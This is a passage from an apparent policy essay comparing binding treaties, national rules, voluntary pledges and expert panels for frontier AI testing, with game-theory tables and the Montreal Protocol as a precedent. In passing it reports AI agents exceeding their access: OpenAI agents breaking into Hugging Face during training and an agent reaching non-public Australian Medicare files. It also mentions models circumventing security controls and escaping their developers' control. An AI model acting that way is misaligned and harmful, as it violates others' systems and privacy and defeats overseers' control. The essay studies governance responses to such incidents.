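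Mutual recognition of test results, which Scholefield and colleagues expect an agreement to need, can also create a ceiling that negotiators did not intend. If a treaty obliged Canada to accept an American institute's result as final, Canada could not order a second test of the same model. A treaty that sets a floor and includes mutual recognition needs to give each country an express right to ask for more testing, at least for dangers the original test did not cover.

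Businesses have good reason to want a ceiling. Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* cites a warning from the International Chamber of Commerce that differing national AI standards are already raising costs. Developers might accept a demanding floor more readily if the same treaty protected them from dozens of incompatible tests. Governments that expect the treaty's rules to be too weak should be reluctant to accept a ceiling, since it would prevent them from setting stricter rules at home.

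### What the Council of Europe's convention would require of a frontier developer

The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI sets low minimum requirements. The UK signed it in September 2024, along with the United States and the EU. Suppose the UK ratified the convention and a company in London wanted to release a new frontier model.

The scope clause covers activities at any point in an AI system's life that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon would plausibly qualify, because it threatens the right to life. If the UK chose "other appropriate measures" for private companies instead of the full obligations, it would still have to "address" the risks in keeping with the convention's purpose, and file a declaration on how it meant to do so. The UK would breach the convention if it did nothing, but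 it might comply by relying on existing law and some official guidance.

The convention does not cover national defence. Its exemption for national security is slightly narrower, since exempt activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. The convention would not require a test of a model that the London company built only for the armed forces, and the government could argue that a version for the intelligence services needed none either.

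The exemption for research on unreleased systems does not apply where testing could itself interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The text leaves unclear whether the exemption would cover the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. They were still in training and evaluation, which suggests that it would. But a party could argue that agents able to break into another company's systems threaten the privacy of the people whose data those systems hold. Each government would be the first to decide which reading to adopt.

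If the UK chose to apply the full obligations to private companies, the risk management clause would matter most to a frontier developer. The government would need measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks, taking into account the severity and likelihood of harm. These measures would have to include monitoring and documentation, alongside the loosely worded duty to test. The UK would also have to provide remedies for people whose human rights an AI system had significantly affected. These duties would not oblige the UK to send an outside tester into the company or block a release if a test went badly, but they would still have a real effect in a country with no system for managing AI risks.

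Supervision would be mostly domestic, and the UK could assign it to an existing regulator. The government would report to the conference of the parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. France could challenge the British rules at the conference or in direct talks, but could not take the UK to a tribunal.

The convention permits only one reservation, which lets federal states adjust their obligations to fit how they divide powers between national and regional government. The scope clauses already leave so much open that few governments would need another. A party can leave at any time on three months' notice.

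The convention needs ratification by five signatories, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. It enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. It was still not in force in September 2026, so this requirement cannot have been met before June of that year.

### What current proposals would bind governments to

Proposals for new agreements vary widely in how much they would leave a government to decide. The most restrictive comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation that opposes building superintelligence. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft agreement, which its Technical Governance Team published in November 2025, claims that building superhuman AI with present methods would most likely cause a catastrophe. The agreement would therefore postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades, until people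 knew how to build it safely. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, monitor smaller ones, restrict research that could lead to superintelligence and keep track of AI chips.

That limit is a tenth of the compute at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. A government that joined would have no decision to make about independent tests for a new model of that size, because training it would be illegal whatever the test results.

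The Conditional AI Safety Treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose would instead allow models above its compute threshold, but only under supervision. Public evaluators would have access to each model's inner workings and test it at intervals during development, not only before release. Accredited private auditors could check the company's security and its safety culture, meaning whether staff understand the risks and management puts protection first. Cloud providers would have to report how much compute their customers used. The treaty would ideally cover civilian and military models, including those governments build themselves, and the proposal has no exemption for an international research laboratory.

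The proposal is unclear about who bears the burden of proof. It says that the institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden on the developer. It then says that governments should ensure a pause if the institutes "determine" that the risk is unacceptable, which puts the burden on the institutes. After testing a model, the institutes may well be neither convinced that it is safe nor able to establish that it is dangerous. A government could then let development continue under the second sentence and be accused of breaching the first. Negotiators would have to resolve this for the treaty to work.

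Singapore's proposal is at a much earlier stage and binds no government yet, because there is no draft to join. Its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly on 26 September 2026 that governments should explore all options, including "a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he thought it too late to halt development. He wanted rigorous testing before deployment, clear limits on what autonomous systems may do, and a way to intervene when they misbehave. Türkiye's president also called for a common legal framework.

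A framework convention sets principles and institutions first and leaves detailed obligations to later agreements called protocols. States that disagree about testing can start by agreeing that AI needs safeguards. But a government that ratifies the framework can still refuse the protocols. The United States ratified the UN's framework convention on climate change in 1992 but never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, which set the emission targets. Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos, whose work Scholefield and colleagues review, suggest listing the protocols at the outset with dates for negotiating them, and specifying early how to check compliance. A list would make delay embarrassing, but it would not oblige any government to ratify a testing protocol.

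The statement that the most governments support is also the least demanding. The President of Finland, who launched the appeal with the prime minister of Norway, published it on 21 September 2026 in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Hindustan Times (2026) counted 22 leaders among the original signatories, none of them from the United States, China, Britain or France. More than 30 countries now back it, according to Regroup Playbook.

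Garekar described the Call as seeking "binding international government oversight", but its text is much weaker. It asks companies to develop safety protocols "including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation". A company cannot make a test legally mandatory for itself, and the Call does not ask governments to pass a law that would. A signatory could therefore require no tests without breaking any commitment in the Call. The Call does ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to "explore" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger a response. The Call does not define these thresholds, and convening states would not give them the power to stop a release.

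Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, argue that the AI industry's own warnings make international legal efforts urgent. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that an agreement can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that others can verify and independently audit. Under such an agreement, a government would have to pass a law and also give the other parties evidence of how its developers behave. Martin and Kelly's case depends on verification working and on each government having a reason to want the restraint.

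### Why information may not be enough

Suppose two governments, A and B, each host leading frontier developers. Each can be strict, requiring independent tests before release, or lax, relying on the developers' own tests. The tables show each government's score for every outcome, with A's first. Each score combines safety, economic growth and military position. The numbers are invented, and the argument depends mainly on how each government ranks the outcomes.

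In the first case, each government prefers strict testing as long as the other does it too.

| | B is strict | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| **A is strict** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A is lax** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is strict, A gets 4 by being strict and 3 by being lax. If B is lax, A gets 2 by being lax and only 1 by being strict, because A's developers fall behind while B's untested models still endanger A's citizens. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Both governments can settle on strict testing, or both can remain lax because neither trusts the other to be strict.

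A's choice depends on the probability *p* that it assigns to B being strict. Strict testing is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p* to A on average, and lax testing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*, so strict testing is better whenever *p* is above one half. Shared information could be enough to raise *p* above that level. If both governments accept the same expert report on the danger, and A can see that B has drafted a testing law, A has good reason to expect B to be strict. A treaty would strengthen that expectation, but the governments may not need one.

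The next case differs only in that a government that is lax while the other is strict gains a commercial or military lead worth 5 instead of 3.

| | B is strict | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| **A is strict** | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| **A is lax** | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Lax testing is now worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 3*p* to A, one point more than strict testing, whatever A believes B will do. The same is true for B. Both therefore choose lax testing and get 2 each, although they would get 4 each if both tested strictly. Even if a panel convinced both governments that strict testing by everyone would be better, each would still gain by choosing lax testing.

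An agreement helps in the second case if the penalty for breaking it is large enough. A 2-point penalty for being lax while the other is strict reduces the 5 to 3, which turns the second table back into the first. If cheating were always detected, any penalty above 1 would remove the temptation. If it were detected only half the time, the penalty would have to exceed 2, so weaker verification requires larger penalties.

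The governments would still be in an assurance game, in which each might hold back for fear that the other would not join. An entry-into-force clause that requires both to ratify can address that fear. If A ratifies and B doesn't, the treaty binds neither, so A can still be lax and gets 2. If both ratify and the penalty deters cheating, each gets 4. Under those assumptions, A never loses by ratifying. The treaty still needs the penalty because the clause doesn't prevent cheating after both have ratified.

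The penalty could be restricted trade. Robert Trager and others propose an international organisation that would certify whether countries meet common AI standards. To keep its certificate, a country would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a plan by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr for middle powers such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU's members. These governments would open their combined markets only to AI companies that met agreed requirements, including testing before deployment and independent audits.

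Retaliation could also serve as the penalty. If the two governments face the same choice every year, and B responds to any cheating by going lax permanently, A gains one point in the year it cheats and loses two in each later year. A gains nothing overall by cheating as long as it values next year at least a third as much as this one. An agreement would help by defining what counts as cheating, so that B does not retaliate over a misunderstanding. But retaliation deters cheating only if there are later rounds, so a government that expected a single year's lead in AI to be decisive would have little to fear from its rival's response the year after.

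Governments might also come to believe that they are in the first case. Aaron Scher, in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, contrasts superintelligence with nuclear weapons, which give their owner a strategic advantage. A misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals its makers failed to set as they intended, would kill its makers along with everyone else. If the expected harm from a shared catastrophe subtracts 2 points from both governments in the second table wherever at least one of them is lax, being lax alone scores 3, less than the 4 for being strict together. Each government then again prefers strict testing if the other does it.

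Scher's argument makes expert advice more valuable, because what a government believes about the danger affects which game it is playing. It also shows the limits of advice. A government that thinks misalignment is unlikely, or trusts its own developers to avoid it, would not subtract the 2 points. The UN Scientific Panel's brief on the Hugging Face incident did not estimate how likely severe loss of control is, so such a government could accept everything in the brief and still see a prisoner's dilemma. If only one government sees a prisoner's dilemma, it will be lax, which gives the other a reason to be lax too.

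Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. In their first table, this holds as long as each government has enough confidence in the other. In the second, being strict is irrational for either government in a single round without a penalty, but joining an agreement that penalised either one for cheating would be rational.

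The game supports a floor rather than a ceiling, because both tables contain a temptation to require too little, and a ceiling does nothing about that. It also shows why a binding agreement that specifies no consequences for a breach may disappoint. A government that breaks its word may find it harder to make other agreements, but if that loss is worth less than one point, the treaty does not change the outcome of the second game.

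### The sovereignty objection

Some governments object to handing over any decisions on national technology policy. At the UN Security Council in September 2026, the American official Michael Kratsios rejected any centralised international control of AI, according to The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on*.

The usual defence of binding agreements is that a government limits its own freedom in exchange for limits on others, and can refuse to join or later withdraw. Most countries would also give up little freedom. In September 2026 Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had reached non-public files on the country's Medicare statistics portal, although a government review found that the agent had accessed no sensitive personal data. Biometric Update notes that this and similar incidents happened during testing, before the systems reached customers.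 Australia had little practical control over how an American company tested its agents in the United States, and an agreement that bound the US government would have given it some influence.

This answer is much less persuasive for the United States or China, which would be giving up control they actually have. Its strength also depends on what they would be asked to delegate. A floor that each country enforces through its own regulator leaves most decisions to that country. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would let a network of institutes decide that a model's risks were unacceptable, and the government of the company concerned would then have to make it stop. Some voters would reasonably object to foreign officials having a say in that. The drafters could limit the network's role to reviewing the evidence, but a government determined to protect its leading developer could then ignore the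 review.

### The danger of locking in a bad rule

Treaties are hard to change, and nobody yet knows which rules will work. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) compare three kinds of international regime for AI, based on preventing its spread, on verification or on an international monopoly, and conclude that it is too soon to tell which is most feasible. A government bound by a floor could add a better test, but if the required test proved useless, it would have to keep imposing that test until the other parties agreed to a change.

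Drafters can reduce this danger by keeping technical details out of the main text. If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* calls its own numerical thresholds guesses and says that such details might be set outside the treaty. The NPT is a precedent, as each country agreed the specifics of nuclear inspections separately with the International Atomic Energy Agency. Miotti and Wasil would have the parties review their compute threshold at least once a year. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler think such thresholds may need revising every couple of months, which would be hard to do at a diplomatic conference. Scholefield and colleagues would leave revision to the safety institutes. Some older treaties have a simplified amendment procedure that allows changes to technical rules without each party's ratification.

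All of these devices make a bad rule easier to correct by giving someone the power to change what governments have promised, so answering the lock-in objection tends to strengthen the sovereignty objection. A sensible compromise would write the main duty into the agreement, such as independent testing of the most capable models, and delegate only the choice of tests and thresholds. Parties could also have the duty expire on a set date unless they renewed it. That would protect them from being permanently bound by a bad rule, but it would also give a reluctant government a regular chance to let a good one lapse.

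### Why negotiated texts come out weak

Negotiators who need everyone's agreement often end up with whatever the least willing government will accept. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the UN General Assembly, called agreement among its 193 members "almost impossible" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). The UN's work on cyber security suggests the same difficulty. According to the Indian Express, governments first convened an expert group in 2004, produced 11 voluntary norms by 2015, and now have a permanent forum that still makes no binding rules.

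A weak treaty can also do harm. A minister under pressure to require outside tests could point to the Council of Europe's convention as proof that the country already meets an international standard. Years of negotiation may also take officials' time and public attention that could have gone into a national law.

Defenders of binding agreements can reply that a weak text may be a first stage. States that join a framework convention meet regularly, report on what they have done and can add protocols as the evidence improves. The 1985 ozone convention led to the Montreal Protocol two years later. But those negotiators had a fairly specific group of chemicals to control, and it is not clear that a vague AI convention would lead to a protocol as quickly.

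Negotiating with fewer countries seems more promising, because two governments need not satisfy the other 191. PauseAI gives priority to the United States and China, followed by the EU, and Scholefield and colleagues consider the first two essential to an effective treaty. But Chatham House, a London think tank, considers enforceable agreements politically untenable for both countries at present. If so, a treaty between them would face the same reluctance, with fewer other governments to press for more.

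LaForge and Orr's coalition of middle powers could write a demanding agreement without waiting for either country. Its members would bind themselves to keep untested models out of their markets, and developers that wanted to sell there would have to comply. The coalition would have much less influence over models that a company trains and uses internally. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had not been released, so a market-access rule would not have required anyone to test them first.

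## National requirements and voluntary pledges: the case for using neither design

LaForge and Orr's coalition would still bind its members to one another. The United States government instead thinks each government should set its own safety requirements for frontier developers and coordinate with others only voluntarily, if at all. OpenAI has proposed a version of this in which countries would also share technical standards.

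### The American statement and OpenAI's proposal

Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026 that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control for superintelligence", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*. The day before, President Trump had told the General Assembly that he wanted "superintelligence" to replace "artificial intelligence" as the name for the whole technology. The word therefore has a wider meaning here than in MIRI's draft treaty, and Kratsios was rejecting global control of AI in general, including today's models.

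He said that "the American people's representatives will legislate and regulate on the American people's behalf" and urged other countries to do the same for their own people. Anews' *US 'totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence'* (2026) also quotes his warning that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance". According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026), he wanted governments to develop their own expertise and institutions, and wanted international cooperation to focus on sharing best practices.

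Kratsios also made the separate claim that AI needs little restraint. He told the Council that the United States would pursue "permissionless innovation", and CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* notes that he had earlier called existential risk an "ideological fixation". But a government could reject every treaty and still license each frontier model at home, so someone who thinks he underestimates the risks could still agree with him about who should decide.

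OpenAI takes the risks more seriously. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* appeared two days before Kratsios spoke. It deals largely with recursive self-improvement, the company's term for AI systems taking on more of the work of developing their successors. OpenAI wants the United States to lead other countries in writing technical standards for frontier models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates models, would run the work with national industry bodies, building on the network of safety institutes in ten other countries. As Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, reports, the standards could cover three things:

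- how to measure the research that AI systems do autonomously inside a company;
- which automated research should trigger immediate human review;
- how to classify and report incidents, with common levels of severity.

OpenAI wrote that these standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements for AI models". Each government would decide whether to put them into law. In Abbott and colleagues' terms, the standards could be very precise while carrying no obligation. For example, Japan and Australia might agree on an exact definition of a severe incident, and Japan could still choose not to require any developer to report one.

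The company points to aviation and financial stability as fields where countries share technical standards without giving up national authority. Finance fits well, since the Basel Committee's standards for banks have no legal force until countries adopt them. Aviation fits less well, because its shared standards operate alongside a binding treaty and mandatory approval. Under the treaty, the Chicago Convention of 1944, a country that departs from an international standard must notify the International Civil Aviation Organization. National regulators also certify each type of airliner before it carries passengers.

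OpenAI does want compulsory rules at home. In September it asked Congress to require, among other things, written notice when a model circumvents security controls, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested a stronger international scheme in July. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) quotes his plan for a forum that would make the technology available to nations and companies that "participate and follow the rules". A government that ignored such a forum might lose access to frontier models, whereas it could ignore the September standards without penalty.

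### Why leave the rules to each country

Kratsios's best argument is about accountability to voters, who can remove their own government over a bad testing rule but cannot remove a foreign official on an international network of safety institutes or a member of the UN Scientific Panel. The same reasoning counts against letting companies set the rules, as Altman acknowledged when he told the Security Council that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone".

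But voters can judge only the rules they can see. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that asks, but does not require, developers of advanced AI models to take part in an assessment of their models' cyber capabilities (Engadget, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*). *What Should Be Done*, published in Hyperdimensional by a former White House staffer, argues that this voluntary programme quickly became an approval regime in practice. The administration had revoked public access to Fable, an Anthropic model, and had apparently asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies. In the author's view, not even the administration knew what a developer had to do to get approval. In August, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller AI labs were unhappy about the secrecy.

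The accountability argument therefore supports laws that a legislature passes in public much more than private understandings between the White House and developers. It also hardly applies to people abroad. Australians, for example, had no vote on the American rules, if any, that applied when an OpenAI agent reached files on their Medicare statistics portal.

A second advantage of national rules is that governments can correct them quickly. An earlier draft of Trump's order proposed a 90-day review before release, and the signed version cut it to 30 days. A president could later lengthen or drop the review, but a treaty with a 30-day minimum would rule out dropping it.

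Countries can also try different rules and compare the results. One might require audits while another relied on incident reports. They would learn little unless they counted incidents in the same way, so OpenAI's proposal for common severity levels would be useful even to governments that agreed on nothing else. Experimenting makes sense when a government can notice and undo its mistakes, such as requiring a test that delays models for no benefit. There is much less reason to experiment when a mistake might let a model escape its developer's control, since the consequences might be irreversible and could reach countries that had chosen a stricter rule.

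AI is still hard to measure, which is another reason not to fix rules early. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes a newer proposal from Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. They favour basing the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the continuation of a text, combined with other evaluations. Yet OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture the gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's published scores, because they come from the company's internal code. If governments had written a perplexity limit into a treaty, developers might have satisfied it while making their models much more capable in ways it didn't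 measure.

That justifies keeping such numbers out of a treaty's main text, but it is a poor reason to have no rules. OpenAI doesn't treat it as one, and its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues for "establishing consensus safeguards today" and strengthening them as capabilities evolve.

Distrust of rival states is a harder objection to answer. In late 2026 a UN General Assembly committee passed a resolution on AI that Russia had drafted with Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua. CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) gives the vote as 79 to 57, with 42 abstentions. Western governments objected especially to the resolution's passages on sharing technology. American officials might reasonably infer that a global body with one vote per country would use AI rules to redistribute technology as well as to make it safer.

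Such resolutions do not oblige the United States to share anything, and it could refuse to join a treaty that the same majority wrote. The danger is greater once a government has joined, because a rival might learn how to copy or attack a model if the treaty gave foreign evaluators access to its inner workings. Leaving such tests to each country's own institute would avoid this, but countries would again have to trust each other's results.

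Keeping decisions national may not reduce the distrust. dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* reports that at the same Council meeting China's ambassador, Fu Cong, accused "certain major Powers" of a "quest for digital hegemony" and condemned "us-versus-them" cliques in technology. Chinese officials would probably see US-led standards the same way, however good they were. The two governments have since agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, which requires less trust than a treaty.

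### What two pledges oblige anyone to do

If governments set their own requirements, most coordination has to come from pledges. Two pledges from autumn 2026 differ in who made them and how much they promised.

Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September with six executives: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes most of the text. The text describes four layers of control: safeguards inside the company, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the rest.

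Governments and companies signed the Paris Declaration on 9 November. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The United States and China did not sign, nor did Google, Meta, xAI or Nvidia. Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both pledges.

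| Subject | White House Accord | Paris Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Outside scrutiny | Companies "believe" each "should" have an outsider assess its controls | Developers "commit" to "support" independent evaluation of models, "where appropriate" |
| Safeguards inside the company | Each "should" implement "robust internal controls" | Developers "commit to implement" ways to shut down models within their control |
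| Common standards | Companies "will meet regularly" to establish them | Governments, researchers and developers "are committed to establishing" a common evaluation framework |
| New law | It "may make sense to codify these steps" | Governments "recognize the need" for legal frameworks to clarify who is accountable for large-scale damage |
| Governments' own conduct | The four layers apply only to companies | Governments "commit to offer" confidential channels for whistleblowers |

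Homeland Security Newswire's criticism of the Accord's use of "believe" and "should" is fair, though the Accord ends more firmly by stating that the companies "are committed" to the controls and audits. The larger weakness is that the outside auditor assesses whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", and the company itself decides what is intended. A developer with weak controls that worked as designed would pass. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the Accord sets no common testing method and names no government-appointed auditor, so two companies could both report clean audits that examined different things.

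The Paris Declaration's promise about shutdown is the firmest safety commitment in either text. It applies "during training and internal use", so it would cover unreleased agents like those that broke into Hugging Face. A developer with no way to stop its own models would plainly have broken this promise. But outsiders would struggle to find this out unless the developer let them investigate or an employee used one of the whistleblower channels.

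The Declaration is much looser on independent testing. After the phrase in the table, it adds that developers will support outside evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company that already kept evaluators out could argue that it was complying. The signatories also commit to "ensure strict compliance with rigorous safety standards", with independent evaluation, but these are only the standards that national authorities have established or recognised. The Declaration does not commit Canada to legislate, and if Canada set no standards, a Canadian developer would have none to comply with.

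The Declaration is weakest on incidents. It "recognizes the value" of better reporting and of exploring whether a mechanism for cooperation would help. It mentions the Call for Control among the efforts it builds on, but does not adopt the Call's idea of an institution that convenes governments when models cross capability thresholds.

### What governments have required on their own

American states have shown that governments can impose duties on frontier developers without a treaty. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish how they manage the most serious risks from their models, and to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of establishing that they occurred. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier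 AI Models* (2026).

These duties are more specific than anything in the Council of Europe's convention, but the bill New York's legislators originally passed in June 2025 went further. It would also have forbidden developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban was removed during negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul over the final text. A treaty requiring a similar ban would have made the provision harder to remove, which opponents of treaties would consider a reason not to have such a treaty.

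Illinois's SB 315 legally requires audits of frontier developers, which the White House Accord presents only as something companies "should" do. An audit need not include a test of the model, so its value depends on what the auditor must examine and against what standard. If auditors check only whether a company follows its own safety plan, a company that follows a weak plan will get a good report. Even so, a developer with a legal duty cannot cancel an audit when money or time is short, as it could if it had only pledged one.

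OpenAI supports turning these state measures into federal law. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, calls the process "reverse federalism" and sees it as groundwork for a global framework led by the United States. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* describes a federal law that would codify the New York and Illinois measures, along with California's SB 53, and then override state laws. This would extend the duties to the whole country, but it would also prevent states from strengthening them. Illinois, for example, could no longer tighten its audit rule if auditors missed something. People who favour national rules because they allow experiments therefore have some reason to be wary of the law.

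The federal government has required little by statute, and industry pressure probably helped weaken its June order. Engadget reports that David Sacks and Musk warned of a chilling effect on AI before the review period shrank. Yet if Hyperdimensional's account is right, the same administration restricted Fable within weeks. A government that has made no international commitments can choose to be lax or strict, and developers and other countries will have trouble predicting which.

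Unlike Illinois, Sierra Leone has a market that a frontier developer on another continent could probably afford to leave rather than comply with a local AI law. Freedom to regulate is therefore of little use to a country like Sierra Leone, which may help explain why its government signed a declaration with so few firm promises.

### Whether pledges change incentives

Homeland Security Newswire objects to the Accord mainly because it does not change the companies' commercial incentives to keep testing frontier capabilities. The article contrasts the Accord with the security agreements that the US government makes with companies over foreign investment, which by law must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. In the prisoner's dilemma set out earlier, a pledge with no penalty leaves the reward for being the only lax side at 5, so each side still does better by being lax.

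OpenAI's experience supports the objection. InfoCom reports that the company suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, which weakened its competitive position. OpenAI complained that it had to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. It had already signed the White House Accord when it complained, so it evidently had not gotten the assurance it wanted from the Accord.

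Yoshua Bengio told the Security Council that governments should not accept the companies' claim that they are trapped in a race. "The race is not a law of nature," he said, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*, and he blamed it on the companies' choices. If he is right, companies could slow down without any change in their incentives, and a pledge might help them do so together. But Bengio urged governments to set up binding international frameworks rather than defer to self-regulation.

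Defenders of pledges can reply that companies work out practices voluntarily and legislators later make them compulsory. Some evidence supports this. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks from their models, and New York has since required publication by law. OpenAI says it was among the first companies to make a voluntary testing agreement with CAISI, and it now wants Congress to require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models. Voluntary practice gives legislators a working example and makes it harder for companies to claim that a rule is impossible to follow.

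White House pledges have a less encouraging history. In 2023 the Biden administration secured voluntary commitments from leading developers, including security testing by outside experts before release. Congress did not require that testing, and Homeland Security Newswire considers the 2026 Accord less detailed than the 2023 commitments. State legislators might have passed their laws even without the Seoul promises, since the risks had become more visible by then.

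A pledge may still change incentives indirectly. Once a company is paying for audits and outside tests, it gains from a law that makes its competitors pay too, so it may lobby for one. It has no similar reason to lobby for rules stricter than its own practice. OpenAI's federal blueprint of June 2026 fits this pattern. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* that the plan would make CAISI's evaluations mandatory, but CAISI could only "recommend mitigations", and the developer could release the model anyway.

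## Expert panels tied to binding rules

Under OpenAI's federal blueprint, a developer could release a model regardless of what CAISI found. People who want to combine expert panels with binding agreements would instead decide the consequences of a finding in advance. Governments would first accept an obligation, such as ensuring that the most dangerous models are tested independently. Experts' findings would then trigger that obligation, tighten it or extend it to more models.

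Some of the best-known AI scientists have argued for tying expert panels to binding rules. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, by Gardels, prints the recommendations that the International Dialogues on AI Safety agreed on in Venice in 2024. The group brings together Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu. It proposed "early-warning thresholds", levels of capability at which a model may be close to doing something unacceptable, such as copying itself autonomously or helping someone build a weapon of mass destruction. Models below the thresholds would need only limited testing. Once a model crossed a threshold, governments could forbid further training or release until independent experts had approved the developer's safety case, a documented argument that the design is unlikely to cause harm. An international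 body would ensure that countries adopted a minimum set of measures, and countries might restrict market access for those that didn't comply.

Bengio does not even want the UN Scientific Panel to recommend policies, but the Venice plan is compatible with that view because governments would write the policy and then give the experts a defined job. The wording of the law determines how far that job stays scientific. Experts can judge whether a safety case meets the law if it sets the highest acceptable probability of harm, but a law that asks only for a "low" probability makes them decide how much risk society should accept.

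Ho and colleagues would keep their expert commission separate from the standard-setter, and they draw on older fields for both. The ozone regime's scientific panel is one precedent for the commission, and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is one for the standard-setter. Both precedents belong to systems with simplified amendment procedures, so governments don't have to ratify each new technical rule.

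### How the Montreal Protocol tightens its own rules

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, chiefly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. It originally required developed countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the late 1990s. Scientists soon found that these cuts would not be enough, but the negotiators had included a way to tighten the limits.

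The parties must review the controls against the latest evidence at least every four years. At least a year before each review, they convene expert panels. There are now three panels, which cover the atmosphere, health and environmental effects, and the technology and cost of replacements. Any party may then propose an adjustment, such as an earlier deadline for a chemical the protocol already controls, and the secretariat circulates the proposal six months before the governments meet.

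The governments must first try to reach consensus on an adjustment. If they can't, a two-thirds majority of those voting can adopt it, provided that includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting. The adjustment then binds every party without ratification, including any that voted against it, normally six months after official notification. A government that cannot accept it can only leave the protocol, which takes a year's notice.

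Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. In 2016 the parties added hydrofluorocarbons by amendment, because these chemicals had replaced many of the older ones but warm the climate. The United States ratified the amendment in 2022, more than three years after it took effect for other countries.

The parties used both procedures early on. In 1990 they adjusted the 50% cut in CFCs to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for developed countries to the start of 1996. At both meetings they also added chemicals by amendment. The parties have adopted their adjustments by consensus, though the threat of a vote probably discouraged obstruction.

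The UN Environment Programme estimates that countries have phased out almost 99% of the ozone-depleting substances the Montreal Protocol controls. In their 2022 assessment, the protocol's scientists expected the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over Antarctica. There has been at least one serious breach. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising for several years, although countries were reporting almost no production. Researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the discovery.

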